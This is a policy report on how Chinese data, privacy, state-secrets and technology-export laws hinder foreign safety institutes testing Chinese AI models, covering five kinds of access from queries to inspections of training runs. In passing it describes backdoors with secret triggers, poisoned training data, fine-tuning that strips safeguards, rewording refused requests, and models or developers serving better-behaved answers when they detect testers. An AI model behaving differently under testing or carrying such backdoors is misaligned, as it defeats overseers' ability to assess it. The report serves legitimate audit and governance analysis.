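# Chinese data-security and technology-export laws as barriers to foreign testing of AI models

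## What would a foreign tester need from a Chinese AI developer?

Chinese data laws restrict what data and personal information may leave the country, and a catalogue of controlled exports restricts what technology may leave. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding large AI models to that catalogue. These rules affect AI safety because a foreign government may need material stored on servers in China to test a Chinese model or check how its developer trained it. Whether the law is an obstacle depends on which material the tester asks for.

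Large language models, such as those of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, each consist of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. The developer produces the weights in a training run, a computation that often uses thousands of chips for weeks. Anyone who has the file can run, modify and examine the model. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) places model releases on a scale from fully closed, where nobody outside the company can use the model, to free to download. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, which makes their models "open-weight". Few developers anywhere also publish the training data and code.

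### Why governments test other countries' models

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, chiefly for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Britain has the AI Security Institute. The American institute, part of the standards agency NIST, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the government renamed it in 2026. Its mission page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists evaluations of "U.S. and adversary SI systems" among its tasks ("SI", short for super intelligence, is the administration's current term for AI). The institute also looks for foreign influence and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a secret trigger sets off. Safety institutes share methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,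 Evaluation, and Science, which has published a list of key practices and open questions, according to NIST.

The most obvious reason to test a foreign model is that people at home already use it. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, compared with 15.8% for American developers. By September 2025, 63% of the new modified models on the platform were based on Chinese models. Meinhardt and colleagues, who collected these figures, also warn against relying on developers' own scores, since CAISI found that many leading models perform differently when someone else runs the tests.

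Another reason is to verify agreements between states. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that governments may refuse to restrain their own AI development unless they can check that rivals do the same. A government worried about a chatbot its citizens use needs to know how the chatbot behaves, but one checking compliance with a limit on training needs to know what happened inside a data centre, which it cannot learn by chatting with the finished product.

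### Five kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) divides an auditor's access into black-box (queries only), white-box (the weights and anything that can be computed from them) and "outside-the-box" (code, documents, data and the developer's own findings). Chinese law instead distinguishes between personal information, other sensitive data and technology, so it helps to split outside-the-box access into three, which makes five kinds of access in total.

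*(1) Query access* means using a model through an API (which lets other software send it requests), a website or an app while the weights stay with the developer. The tester writes prompts, collects the answers and scores them. This is enough to measure how well a model writes code, or to test whether it will help with an attack after the user rewords a refused request. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system.

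A tester with only query access can show that a failure exists but cannot show that a model has no backdoor, because there are far too many possible prompts to try. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that filters around the public version of a product can hide what the model is able to do, and that limits on the number of requests may leave too few answers for sound statistics. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that a dishonest developer might recognise the tester from the prompts or the internet address and serve better-behaved answers, although they think such tests may be hard to spot. A cooperative developer can make query access much more useful without sharing the weights, by providing a version without refusal training, switching off the filters and showing the model's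 raw reasoning.

*(2) Weight access* means holding the weights or examining them directly. The tester can fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on new examples. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training almost entirely, so fine-tuning can show what a criminal could turn a model into after downloading it. The tester can also search for attacks mathematically instead of by guesswork, and can look at the model's internal state while it works. For example, a tester may worry that a model shifts its answers to suit the user's politics. Queries can only provide examples for or against this. With the weights, the tester can check whether the user's politics are recoverable from the model's internal state. If they are not, that is much better evidence that the model will not pander in this way. Casper and colleagues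 concede that the methods for reading a model's internal state are still imperfect.

A tester cannot tell from the weights how a model came to be as it is. If the model is easy to misuse, for example, somebody may have trained its safeguards away, or the intended safeguards may never have worked. Baker and colleagues use this example to illustrate why a verifier may want to know a model's training history as well as its behaviour.

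A developer can give testers access to a model's weights without handing over the file. It can run the testers' programs on its own servers without letting anyone copy the weights, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, or it can have the testers work in a secure room on its premises. This makes a large difference under Chinese export law, because China's Ministry of Commerce says the core question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to abroad (Xie and Huang, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, Xinhua, 2026).

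*(3) Internal test results and safety documents* include the developer's own evaluation reports, transcripts of staff trying to make the model misbehave, and descriptions of its filters and their thresholds. Developers may share anything from a bare assurance to full reports with methods and transcripts. OpenAI, for example, once gave METR, an American non-profit evaluator, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Full reports let an outsider see what the developer looked for and what it overlooked, and spend limited testing time on the gaps.

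A tester cannot tell from documents alone whether the reported results hold for the model that people actually use. Charnock and colleagues mention developers who publish only the scores obtained with safeguards on, which makes a system look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. To check for this, the tester has to test the model itself. The most complete documents are also hazardous, because a transcript may contain details about a particular pathogen or a way past the filters. Any government might hesitate to let such a file go abroad.

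*(4) Training data and user logs* are the material the model learned from and the records of what users typed and what it replied. With the training data, a tester can check what dangerous knowledge a model may have picked up, whether someone planted poisoned examples, and whether questions from a public test leaked into training and inflated the score. Casper and colleagues describe audits of widely used public datasets that found hateful content and child-abuse material earlier users had missed. Logs show how people use a model after its release, including in ways no tester thought to try.

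A tester who receives only a dataset cannot tell whether the developer trained the model on it or left something out before handing it over. User logs almost inevitably contain personal information, and training data collected from the internet usually does too. As a partial alternative, a developer can disclose the dataset's proportions by topic and language, or let a tester run controlled searches while the dataset stays where it is.

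*(5) Inspection of a training run* is meant to establish that a model came from the data, code and amount of computing that the developer declared. Inspectors might visit the data centre or work from logs, code and saved intermediate versions of the model. In one scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, trusted chips repeat parts of the declared computation to check whether the results match, and power meters help to show whether the data centre's chips also did undeclared work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes such audits, which expose false declarations afterwards, from live monitoring of chips, which catches a forbidden computation as it runs.

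*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, citing the precedent of nuclear inspectors, but notes that visits are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Baker and colleagues are more guarded about the technical methods, which they expect a determined state could evade until much more research is done. They consider interviews and whistleblower programmes closer to ready. Even a perfect inspection of one data centre would not show whether the developer had trained another model in an undeclared facility, or whether the inspected model is safe. Safety has to be assessed by testing the model.

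*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes a range of access in which, leaving aside the cost of resources, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. This creates a basic conflict with export control, because the access that is most informative to a tester is also the most valuable to a competitor, and a ministry that guards technology has no obvious reason to treat the two differently.

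### Released and unreleased models

A foreign institute can download a released open-weight model, which gives it query access and weight access without asking anyone in China. If a model is released but its weights stay with the company, the institute has query access on the same terms as any customer. In both cases, the internal documents, the data and the training run remain with the developer.

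Before a model is released, outsiders can test it only if the developer gives them access. Testing is most useful at this stage because the developer can still fix or withhold a dangerous model, and weights can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. In the United States, access depends on voluntary agreements, and CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release (CDO Magazine, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Even willing companies allow little time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

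The Chinese government may influence whether a foreign tester gets access to a model before the developer decides. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July 2026 Reuters report that the authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

### The authorities and the laws

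The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, cybersecurity, data security and privacy. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* describes it as a merged body of party and state. It has unusual political weight because it runs the secretariat of a top-level commission chaired by Xi Jinping, as the China scholar Rogier Creemers explains in *In a League of Its Own* (The Diplomat, 2023). The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs technology export controls and issues the export catalogue jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology. The state security organs, above all the Ministry of State Security, conduct intelligence work. CLAWS, an Indian army think tank, expects the CAC to coordinate with them in a crisis (*Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)*, 2026). The CAC, the police and the industry ministry handle most of the day-to-day enforcement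 of the data laws, according to IAPP's *China's key enforcement agencies and lessons learned from recent actions*.

The table's dates for the data laws come from Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), except the 2016 date, which comes from IAPP. For the export catalogue, the table uses the July 2025 version in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). The Ministry of Commerce's *Announcement on the Adjustment of the "Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted"* (2025) names the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology imports and exports as the catalogue's legal basis.

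| Law or rule | Dates | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | Enacted 2016; amendments in force 1 January 2026 | Networks, and data that operators of critical infrastructure hold |
| Data Security Law | Promulgated 10 June 2021; in force 1 September 2021 | Data of all kinds |
| Personal Information Protection Law | Promulgated 20 August 2021; in force 1 November 2021 | Personal information |
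| Regulation on Network Data Security Management | Promulgated 30 September 2024; in force 1 January 2025 | Data and personal information (detailed rules under the three laws above) |
| Export catalogue | Algorithms included since 2020; latest revision July 2025 | Technology |
| October 2026 draft additions to the catalogue | Published 16 October 2026; comments closed 15 November 2026 | Technology (23 AI items, large models among them) |

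## What does the Data Security Law stop from leaving China, and who can permit it?

Under the Data Security Law, a company needs clearance from the CAC before it sends "important data" abroad, and official approval before it gives any data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement body. This law does not restrict most other exports of data. A foreign tester therefore has to know whether the material it wants is important data and whether the tester itself is a law-enforcement body, neither of which is obvious from the law's text.

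### Ordinary, important and core data

The National People's Congress' official English version of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) defines data as "any record of information in electronic or any other form". Article 21 grades data by their importance to the economy and society, and by the harm that would result if somebody altered, leaked or misused them. Core data are the highest grade and concern national security, the lifelines of the national economy, important aspects of people's lives or major public interests. The law requires a stricter system for core data but contains no procedure for exporting them. Important data are the next grade. A national coordination body oversees the catalogue of important data, and regions and ministries draw up detailed lists for their own areas and industries. Chinese officials call everything else general data.

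The network data regulation defines important data more fully, as data that either come from particular fields, groups or regions or reach a certain precision and scale, and whose leak or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. The CAC repeated this definition in a Q&A, which Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy* translates. A cautious lawyer could read the definition to cover much of what a leading AI company holds.

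In March 2024 the CAC made the rule much easier to apply. Under the *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (translated by Hao, 2024), companies must still identify and declare their important data, but they need not seek clearance for data unless a department or region has told them it is important or publicly announced that it is. Without such a notice or announcement, a developer may treat its records of a training run as general data. The provisions also exempt data from academic cooperation if it contains no personal information or important data.

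A foreign tester cannot fully rely on this default. A ministry can notify a single company in private, so there is no public register where the tester can check the status of a file. The provisions also do not prevent a ministry from sending the notice after it hears that a foreign institute is interested.

The CAC repeated this default in its questions and answers of April 2025, which also referred companies to a national standard, GB/T 43697-2024, whose appendix explains how to recognise important data. Global Times reported the CAC's accompanying assurance that general data may flow freely across borders. The CAC published another set of questions and answers in July 2026, about transferring staff information abroad, according to Mok (2026), *Questions and Answers on Policies and Regulations for Administration of the Security*.

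### How a company gets permission to export important data

Under Article 31, the CAC sets the export procedure for most companies. It issued the procedure in measures of July 2022 and changed parts of it in March 2024. Suppose a developer in Shanghai wants to send its records of how well a model helped with cyberattacks to a British safety institute, and a ministry has told the developer that such records are important data.

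1. The developer assesses the risks of the transfer and draws up a contract or similar document in which the institute accepts duties to protect the data.
2. The developer applies to Shanghai's cyberspace administration, which has five working days to check that the file is complete and pass it to the national CAC. The national CAC has seven working days to decide whether to accept the application.
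3. The CAC consults other departments. It examines whether the transfer is necessary, how sensitive the data are, and how well the recipient and the laws of the recipient's country would protect them. It has 45 working days for this, or longer in complicated cases.
4. The CAC approves or refuses the transfer. If the developer disagrees, it has 15 working days to ask for a second review, whose result is final.
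5. An approval lasts three years, and the CAC may extend it by another three. If the purpose of the transfer or the type of data changes, the developer has to apply again.

The time limits in steps 2 and 3 add up to 57 working days, nearly three times the 20 business days in the European code of practice. Testing also tends to raise new questions. If the institute sees something odd in the records and asks for a different kind of log, the developer may need a new approval. Only the developer can apply, so the institute cannot start the process or appeal a refusal.

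The CAC's filing guidance treats data as exported if someone abroad can view, retrieve or download them from a server in China, so the developer would still have to follow the procedure if it kept the files in Shanghai and let the institute log in.

The CAC approves many applications. By March 2025 it had completed 298 assessments, of which 44 involved important data, and it refused 7 of the 44. Those 44 applications covered 509 data items, and the CAC cleared 325 of them, or 64%. An applicant had a good chance of approval but could easily lose part of what it asked for. The CAC published these figures itself, without saying how many applicants were AI companies or how many recipients were foreign governments. The figures also exclude any data that companies did not apply to export because they expected a refusal.

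A developer that holds important data would also find it hard to send the data abroad unnoticed. It must regularly assess the risks of handling the data and report the types and amounts to the authorities. Allen & Gledhill's *China introduces new requirements for network data security risk assessments* describes joint rules adopted in June 2026 that turned this general duty into an annual procedure with fixed deadlines. Cross-border transfers are among the most visible enforcement priorities in China, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *China intensifies its enforcement of data protection* (2026), and regulators check whether a company's actual transfers stay within the approved scope.

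The government can also stop a transfer outside this procedure. Article 24 lets it open a national security review of any data handling that may affect national security, and the decision is final. Article 25 applies export controls to data that are controlled items, which links this law to the export catalogue. Article 26 allows countermeasures against a country that discriminates against China in trade or investment related to data or data technology. If relations with the United States worsened, China could use Article 26 to justify restricting data for American organizations, including those that only want to test models for safety.

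### Critical infrastructure and the Cybersecurity Law

Operators of critical information infrastructure have a stricter duty than other companies to keep data in China. Article 39 of the amended Cybersecurity Law requires them to store in China the personal information and important data that they collect or generate there (CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026 translation). They may send this data abroad only when business needs make it truly necessary, and only after a security assessment. They need the assessment to export any amount of personal information, while other companies need it only above certain volumes.

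Critical infrastructure includes important systems in telecommunications, information services, energy, finance and transport, and any other system whose failure or leaks could severely endanger national security or the public interest. Chambers explains that the authorities responsible for each industry designate the operators, so an AI developer cannot decide its own status. A developer whose model only answers questions from the public may well not be designated, but one that runs cloud services for banks and ministries is more likely to be.

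The 2026 amendments left this duty in place. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) lists higher fines, state support for AI development and a wider reach abroad among the changes. Before 2026, the provision on foreign actors applied only to those who had caused serious consequences by endangering critical infrastructure. According to Conventus Law, any foreign activity that endangers China's cybersecurity now creates liability, and the authorities can freeze assets if the harm is severe. A foreign institute seems unlikely to incur liability by asking a public chatbot difficult questions, but the risk would be much higher if it tried to break into the chatbot's servers to test how well the developer protects the model's weights.

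### The ban on giving data to foreign authorities

Under Article 36, no organisation or individual in China may provide data of any class stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body unless the competent Chinese authorities approve. The law defines data so broadly that this includes a staff email or a page of test scores. Because the ban is on providing data, it applies whether a developer volunteers them or is answering a demand.

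Under the same article, China's competent authorities handle foreign requests according to the relevant treaties and agreements, or the principle of "equality and reciprocity". China could therefore agree with another government to give testers access without changing the law, as it has done for American audit inspectors. Under the reciprocity principle, Beijing could reasonably ask for comparable access to American or European models.

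The law does not identify the "competent authorities". Foreign courts that seek evidence in civil cases usually go through the Ministry of Justice. A body that wants to test an AI model has no equally obvious place to apply, and the CAC, the Ministry of Commerce or the industry ministry might each claim authority over the decision or decline to make it.

The fines in the table come from the National People's Congress text. The authorities can also suspend the company's business or revoke its licence in serious cases under Articles 46 and 48, and in all cases under the core-data rule.

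| Violation | Fine for the organisation | Fine for the people responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the core-data rules and endangering national interests (Article 45) | 2–10 million yuan | None in this provision, but prosecution is possible |
| Exporting important data without clearance (Article 46) | Up to 1 million yuan; 1–10 million in serious cases | Up to 100,000 yuan; 100,000–1 million in serious cases |
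| Giving data to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without approval (Article 48) | Up to 1 million yuan; 1–5 million if the consequences are serious | Up to 100,000 yuan; 50,000–500,000 if the consequences are serious |

Ten million yuan is about 1.5 million US dollars, which a large AI company could easily pay. Losing its business licence would hurt it far more, and the personal fines give managers a reason to refuse even if the company would take the risk.

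### State secrets and espionage

The Data Security Law leaves state secrets to the State Secrets Law, whose revised version has been in force since May 2024. Article 28 of that law forbids taking or sending documents or devices containing state secrets out of the country without approval. It also forbids illegally obtaining or holding them, so both the sender and the recipient can break the law. An ordinary chatbot company may hold no state secrets, but one that adapts its models for the army or a ministry probably does.

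The revised Anti-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, is a greater worry for testers because it protects not only secrets but also other documents, data, materials and items "related to national security and interests", a phrase the law does not define. Any foreign institution can commit espionage under the law by stealing, buying or soliciting such material, even if it has no ties to a spy agency. A person in China who colludes with the institution is also liable. If an engineer emailed a foreign institute an unclassified report on how well a model finds software flaws, state security officers could argue that the report relates to national security, and the engineer would have had no list to consult beforehand.

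Supplying state secrets or intelligence to a foreign body is a crime that can bring a life sentence in the gravest cases. Both the tester and the engineer could in principle be charged, but the engineer in Hangzhou faces much more risk because Chinese authorities mostly can't arrest a tester who stays in London. They would easily become suspicious, since the British and American safety institutes both work with their countries' national-security agencies.

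### Are weights, logs and test results "important data"?

Model weights, training logs and test results are all data under Article 3, because each is a record of information in electronic form. Weights can be subject to both the Data Security Law and export control on technology, because Article 25 covers data that are also controlled items.

Officials decide whether such data are *important*, and the best public evidence of their thinking is a list from Beijing. The March 2024 provisions allow free-trade zones to publish lists of the data that need clearance or another formal step before export. A company in the zone may export anything not on the list without those steps. The Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025版）*, the 2025 edition of the city's list, has a section on AI training data. It classifies as important the "high-value sensitive data"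 that arise in research and design and bear on the industry's competitiveness. Its examples are algorithm source code, key component data, control programs, foundation model data, data-mining results and test data.

"Foundation model data" could easily mean weights, and a cautious lawyer for a developer would read it that way. The notes below the section suggest a narrower meaning, limited to exports of training data in the form of text, speech or images. They define training data as the important data and personal information within the samples used to train a model. Weights are the output of training, so this definition does not cover them. But the examples include source code, which is not a training sample either. The section is inconsistent, and a lawyer could defend either reading.

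The same list's section on self-driving cars is clearer. It counts algorithm files, source code and "algorithm parameters" as important data if they affect national scientific strength or international competitiveness. A model's weights are parameters, so the drafters evidently believed that weights can be important data. They included parameters explicitly for cars but not for AI in general, which supports the narrow reading of the AI section. Officials would need to make only a small change to the list to cover language models.

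Chinese developers' habit of publishing their weights supports the same conclusion. If those weights had been important data, each release would have been an export that needed clearance. The authorities are unlikely to have overlooked this for years, so they have probably not regarded the weights of released models as important data. This is much weaker evidence about unreleased models. The Chinese government's latest proposal for restricting large models, the October 2026 draft, also uses the export catalogue, though it has separate rules for models trained on core or important data.

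Training logs and test results are harder to classify. "Test data" in the Beijing list may mean the questions in a test, the results, or both. Internal logs are unpublished and often reveal how a developer achieved its results, so they fit the phrase about competitiveness better than the weights of a model anyone can download. The AI section also classifies as important any text, image or sound whose leak could endanger national security or public health. A table of mathematics test scores does not fit that description, but a transcript of a model explaining how to make a pathogen more infectious fits it almost exactly. The limit to training data would again be an argument against applying it to the transcript.

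The national data-security coordination body approved the 2024 edition of Beijing's list, and the city filed it with the CAC, according to the Beijing Municipal Commerce Bureau's *《中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境负面清单管理办法（试行）》《中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024版）》政策解读*. The list applies to companies registered in Beijing's two special zones. DeepSeek and Alibaba are based in Hangzhou, outside those zones. However, the CAC allows other free-trade zones to adopt an existing list for the same field, so Beijing's wording may spread.

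Even a company whose data are not on the list cannot send them abroad without official review. The Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）申报指南（2026版）* (2026), a guide for applicants, requires a company that wants to use the list to file an application and a written undertaking. District officials have ten working days to give a first opinion on whether the list applies, and several city departments then review the application together. Under the city's trial rules for managing the list, the responsible departments include the police and the state security bureau, so a request to send material to a foreign government's testers would come before the bureau that handles counter-espionage.

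### Is a safety institute a law-enforcement body?

The Data Security Law does not define "law-enforcement body". The Chinese term, 执法机构 (quoted in DigiChina's *Translation*, 2021), is broader than the English phrase, which mostly suggests police and prosecutors. Chinese lawyers routinely apply it to regulators. For example, the Chambers guide describes the CAC as in charge of law enforcement, although the CAC mostly works through informal talks, inspections and orders to correct mistakes. The term therefore probably covers a body that supervises companies and can penalise them.

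On this understanding, Article 36 does not cover a purely technical institute. Neither CAISI nor the British AI Security Institute can order a company to hand over its files or fine it for refusing. The natural reading is that a Chinese developer would need no approval under Article 36 to send such an institute general data.

A Chinese official could still object that the institute belongs to a government that enforces laws. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also administers American export controls and has used them against Chinese technology companies. If the institute passed a developer's records to enforcement officials, the developer would have indirectly supplied a law-enforcement body. Article 36 does not make clear whether it covers indirect transfers. A written promise to use the material only for testing would help, but a careful company would probably ask its regulator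 first, and the regulator might find it safest to refuse.

The EU AI Office is different because it is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's AI Act. Under that act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. This counts as law enforcement under Chinese law, so a developer in China would very likely need approval to answer such a demand with data stored there.

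In 2024, the European Commission inspected the European subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese state-owned maker of security scanners, while investigating whether foreign subsidies had distorted competition. It demanded employees' mailboxes stored on servers in China. Nuctech argued that Articles 31 and 36 of the Data Security Law, together with the personal information and state secrets laws, restricted the transfer and carried criminal penalties, according to A&O Shearman's *EU foreign subsidy regulation general court refuses to suspend*. The EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand in August 2024.

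Nuctech's reading of Article 36 is only a litigant's argument, but it treats the European Commission, acting as a competition regulator, as a law-enforcement body, and the AI Office is part of the Commission. The EU's response is that companies that choose to do business in its internal market cannot, in principle, use another country's law as an excuse for breaking EU rules, according to Mei (2026), *China’s Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU’s Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*. MLex's *EU court questions Nuctech’s ‘accessibility’ of Chinese information in FSR raid* reported that Nuctech told the judges at a hearing in April 2026 that it had handed over digital information "under duress" even though it risked breaking China's data security law. The main case was still pending after that hearing, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech*.

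In May 2026 China's Ministry of Justice declared the Commission's demands improper and forbade all organisations and individuals to carry them out or help to do so. It relied on a regulation issued a month earlier against foreign states that apply their laws beyond their borders. This was the government's first use of the regulation, according to *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech as “Unjustified”* (Laprévote, Kaniecki and colleagues, 2026). Those who disobey risk fines and restrictions on trade, travel and data transfers. An affected company can ask the Ministry for an exemption, which Mei considers the only way out of the conflict.

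This is a closer precedent for the AI Office than anything in Article 36. The new regulation applies regardless of whether the foreign body counts as law enforcement or the data are important. The ministry considers, among other factors, whether the foreign measure violates international law, has too weak a connection with the foreign state, or harms China's interests. In the Nuctech case, it objected partly because the Commission had asked for so much. A narrow request for one model's safety tests would be easier to defend than a demand for whole mailboxes, but the ministry would still decide whether it was acceptable.

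The AI Office has an advantage that the Commission lacked in the Nuctech case, because some of the documents it needs may be stored in Europe. Under the AI Act, many developers from outside the EU must appoint a representative in Europe who keeps a copy of the model's technical documentation for the AI Office. Article 36 applies to data "stored within the territory" of China, so it does not cover a copy already in Brussels. If the developer sent the documents to its representative as general data before any investigation began, the AI Office could read them without requesting anything from anyone in China. Chinese officials might see this as a way around Article 36, and they could stop future copies by notifying the developer that the documents are important data.

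## When does the personal information law block training data or user logs?

A Chinese developer may send small batches of ordinary user logs abroad without asking any regulator. For larger or more sensitive batches, it must first sign a standard contract, obtain a certificate or pass a security assessment. Under the Personal Information Protection Law it also needs each user's separate consent. Few people who have misused a chatbot would agree to let a foreign government read their conversations, so an institute that studies misuse will mostly have to use anonymised logs, which the law does not cover.

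The *Personal Information Protection Law of China* (2021), as translated by China Justice Observer, defines personal information as any recorded information "related to an identified or identifiable natural person". This includes a chat log linked to an account or phone number and a training-set web page that names its author. The law protects everyone whose information a company processes in China, including foreigners.

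The law also applies to organisations abroad that use personal information to analyse or evaluate the behaviour of people in China. On the law's wording, a British institute that studied how Chinese users misuse a chatbot would therefore have duties of its own, even after the logs had arrived in London. Article 53, as translated in DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, requires such an organisation to set up an entity or appoint a representative in China, which a government body might well refuse to do.

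### Three routes for exports

Under Article 38, a developer that truly needs to send personal information abroad has three main routes:

- *Security assessment:* the CAC reviews the transfer in advance, as it does for important data.
- *Standard contract:* the developer and the foreign recipient sign a contract based on the CAC's template, and the developer files it with the regulator.
- *Certification:* a specialised body certifies the developer's protection of personal information under the CAC's rules.

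The CAC and the market regulator issued the certification rules in October 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to CMS's *China issues Measures for the Certification of the Cross-Border Transfer* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *China's Data Outbound Rules Update* (2025) describes them as the last of the "three pillars". Certification does not help a developer that lacks its users' consent, because the developer must notify people, obtain their separate consent and assess the effects on them before it applies, as China Daily's *China improves regulations on personal information outbound transfer* (2025) explains.

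A foreign safety institute might be reluctant to sign a contract that a Chinese regulator drafted. Certification would not fully solve this, because every transfer route requires the developer to make sure the recipient protects the information to Chinese standards.

The March 2024 provisions, translated in Deloitte's *Regulations on Promoting and Regulating the Cross-border Data Flow* (2024), determine which route applies. The table shows the rules for companies that do not operate critical infrastructure. The count of people resets every 1 January and includes everyone whose information the developer has exported since then to any recipient.

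| Number of people | Ordinary personal information | Sensitive personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | None of the three routes | Standard contract or certification |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | None of the three routes | Security assessment |
| 100,000 to 1 million | Standard contract or certification | Security assessment |
| Over 1 million | Security assessment | Security assessment |

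Sensitive personal information is information whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property. Examples in Article 28 include biometrics, religious belief, health, bank accounts and movements, as well as all personal information about children under 14.

These thresholds are much looser than the earlier ones. Under the CAC's measures of July 2022, a company that handled the personal information of more than a million people needed a security assessment to export any of it. The company behind any popular chatbot would have passed that threshold. The thresholds now depend on how many people's information the company exports. Article 40 still requires any company that handles more personal information than a volume set by the CAC to store it in China, as critical-infrastructure operators must, but the company can export it without a security assessment where the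 CAC's rules allow.

The provisions also exempt transfers necessary for a contract with the person concerned (such as a hotel booking), for managing staff across borders, or for protecting life, health or property in an emergency, but none of these exemptions covers a planned study of misuse.

### Separate consent

A transfer that needs none of the three routes still needs consent. Article 39 requires the developer to tell people who the foreign recipient is, how to contact it, what it will do with their information and how they can exercise their rights against it. They must then agree to the transfer separately, so accepting the chatbot's terms is not enough. The CAC's Q&A of July 2026 restated these duties, according to Hunton's *China publishes official Q&A on administrative policies for cross-border data transfers* (2026).

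Asking users for consent would ruin many studies of misuse. Suppose a developer asks 50,000 users whether a foreign safety institute may read their chats. Users who asked for recipes are much more likely to agree than those who asked for malware, so most of the misuse would be missing from the institute's sample.

European companies can sometimes process personal information without consent because they have a "legitimate interest" in doing so. Chambers points out that Chinese law does not recognise this ground. Article 13 has other exceptions, such as those for legal duties, public health emergencies and news reporting, but none for safety research.

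An exception in Article 13 may help with training data. It waives consent for processing information that people have lawfully made public, within reasonable limits and unless they refuse. A developer could therefore argue that it need not ask everyone named on the websites in its training set. An official could reply that giving the set to a foreign government exceeds reasonable limits, or that it affects people's interests so much that Article 27 requires consent. Even if the developer won this argument, it would need a security assessment if the set named more than a million people, as a large web dataset easily can.

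### Three requests for chat logs

Suppose a foreign institute asks a developer in Hangzhou for chat logs. The developer does not operate critical infrastructure, has exported no other personal information this year, and has received no notice that the logs are important data.

*(1) Logs of 50,000 users, to study misuse.* If the logs contain only ordinary personal information, the developer needs none of the three routes, but it does need consent and an impact assessment, and it must keep the assessment report for at least three years. Real chat logs probably also contain sensitive details, because people ask chatbots about their illnesses and debts. If even one user's logs contain such details, the developer needs a standard contract or certification. If the logs of more than 10,000 users (one in five) contain them, it needs a security assessment.

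*(2) Logs of 2 million users.* The developer needs a security assessment whatever the logs contain. The CAC explained in its Q&A of April 2025 how it judges whether a transfer is necessary, according to DLA Piper's *China CAC publishes official Q&As for cross-border data transfer regulation* (2025). The institute should therefore expect to explain why a smaller sample would not do. For common misuse, a smaller sample is usually enough. If one user in 100 misuses the chatbot, a random sample of 50,000 measures the rate to within about 0.1 percentage points. But if one user in 100,000 seeks help with a biological weapon, a sample of 50,000 will more likely than not contain none, while 2 million would contain about 20. The institute has the best case for a large transfer when it is looking for rare and very dangerous behaviour, but officials may also be most reluctant to let those logs leave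 China.

*(3) Logs of 20,000 users that contain health details.* This request covers fewer than half as many people as the first, but the developer needs a security assessment because the limit for sensitive information is 10,000 people. If the institute can do without the health details and the developer reliably removes them, none of the three routes applies.

### Free-trade zones

The free-trade zones' lists can also raise the limits for personal information. Tianjin published the first list in May 2024, and eight zones had lists by autumn 2025, according to Huld's *The “Negative Lists” Easing Data Export in China’s FTZs*. Guangdong has also adopted rules for such lists. The rules, which appear on MOFCOM's website, give the province's state security department a part in managing the lists.

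Beijing issued the current version of its list, which includes the section on AI training data, on 8 May 2026, according to Reed Smith's *Data policies for free trade zones* (2026). The Beijing Municipal Government raised the limit for sensitive information from 10,000 people to 100,000 for text exported for model training, algorithm development or product testing. The limit for audio and images is 50,000 people. The developer must first process the material to meet a set of basic security requirements for generative AI.

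If the developer in the example were in Beijing, it could send the 20,000 logs with health details under a standard contract or certification. The list has no entry for ordinary personal information exported for the same three purposes. Read literally, the list would let the developer send 2 million ordinary logs without using any of the three routes. The drafters may not have intended this, and the developer would still have to persuade the officials who review its filing.

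The developer would also have to show that the logs are training data under the list's definition. It could show this if it trains its models on users' conversations, but not if it keeps the logs only for billing or complaints. The developer would still need consent, because the lists remove only the requirement to use one of the three routes.

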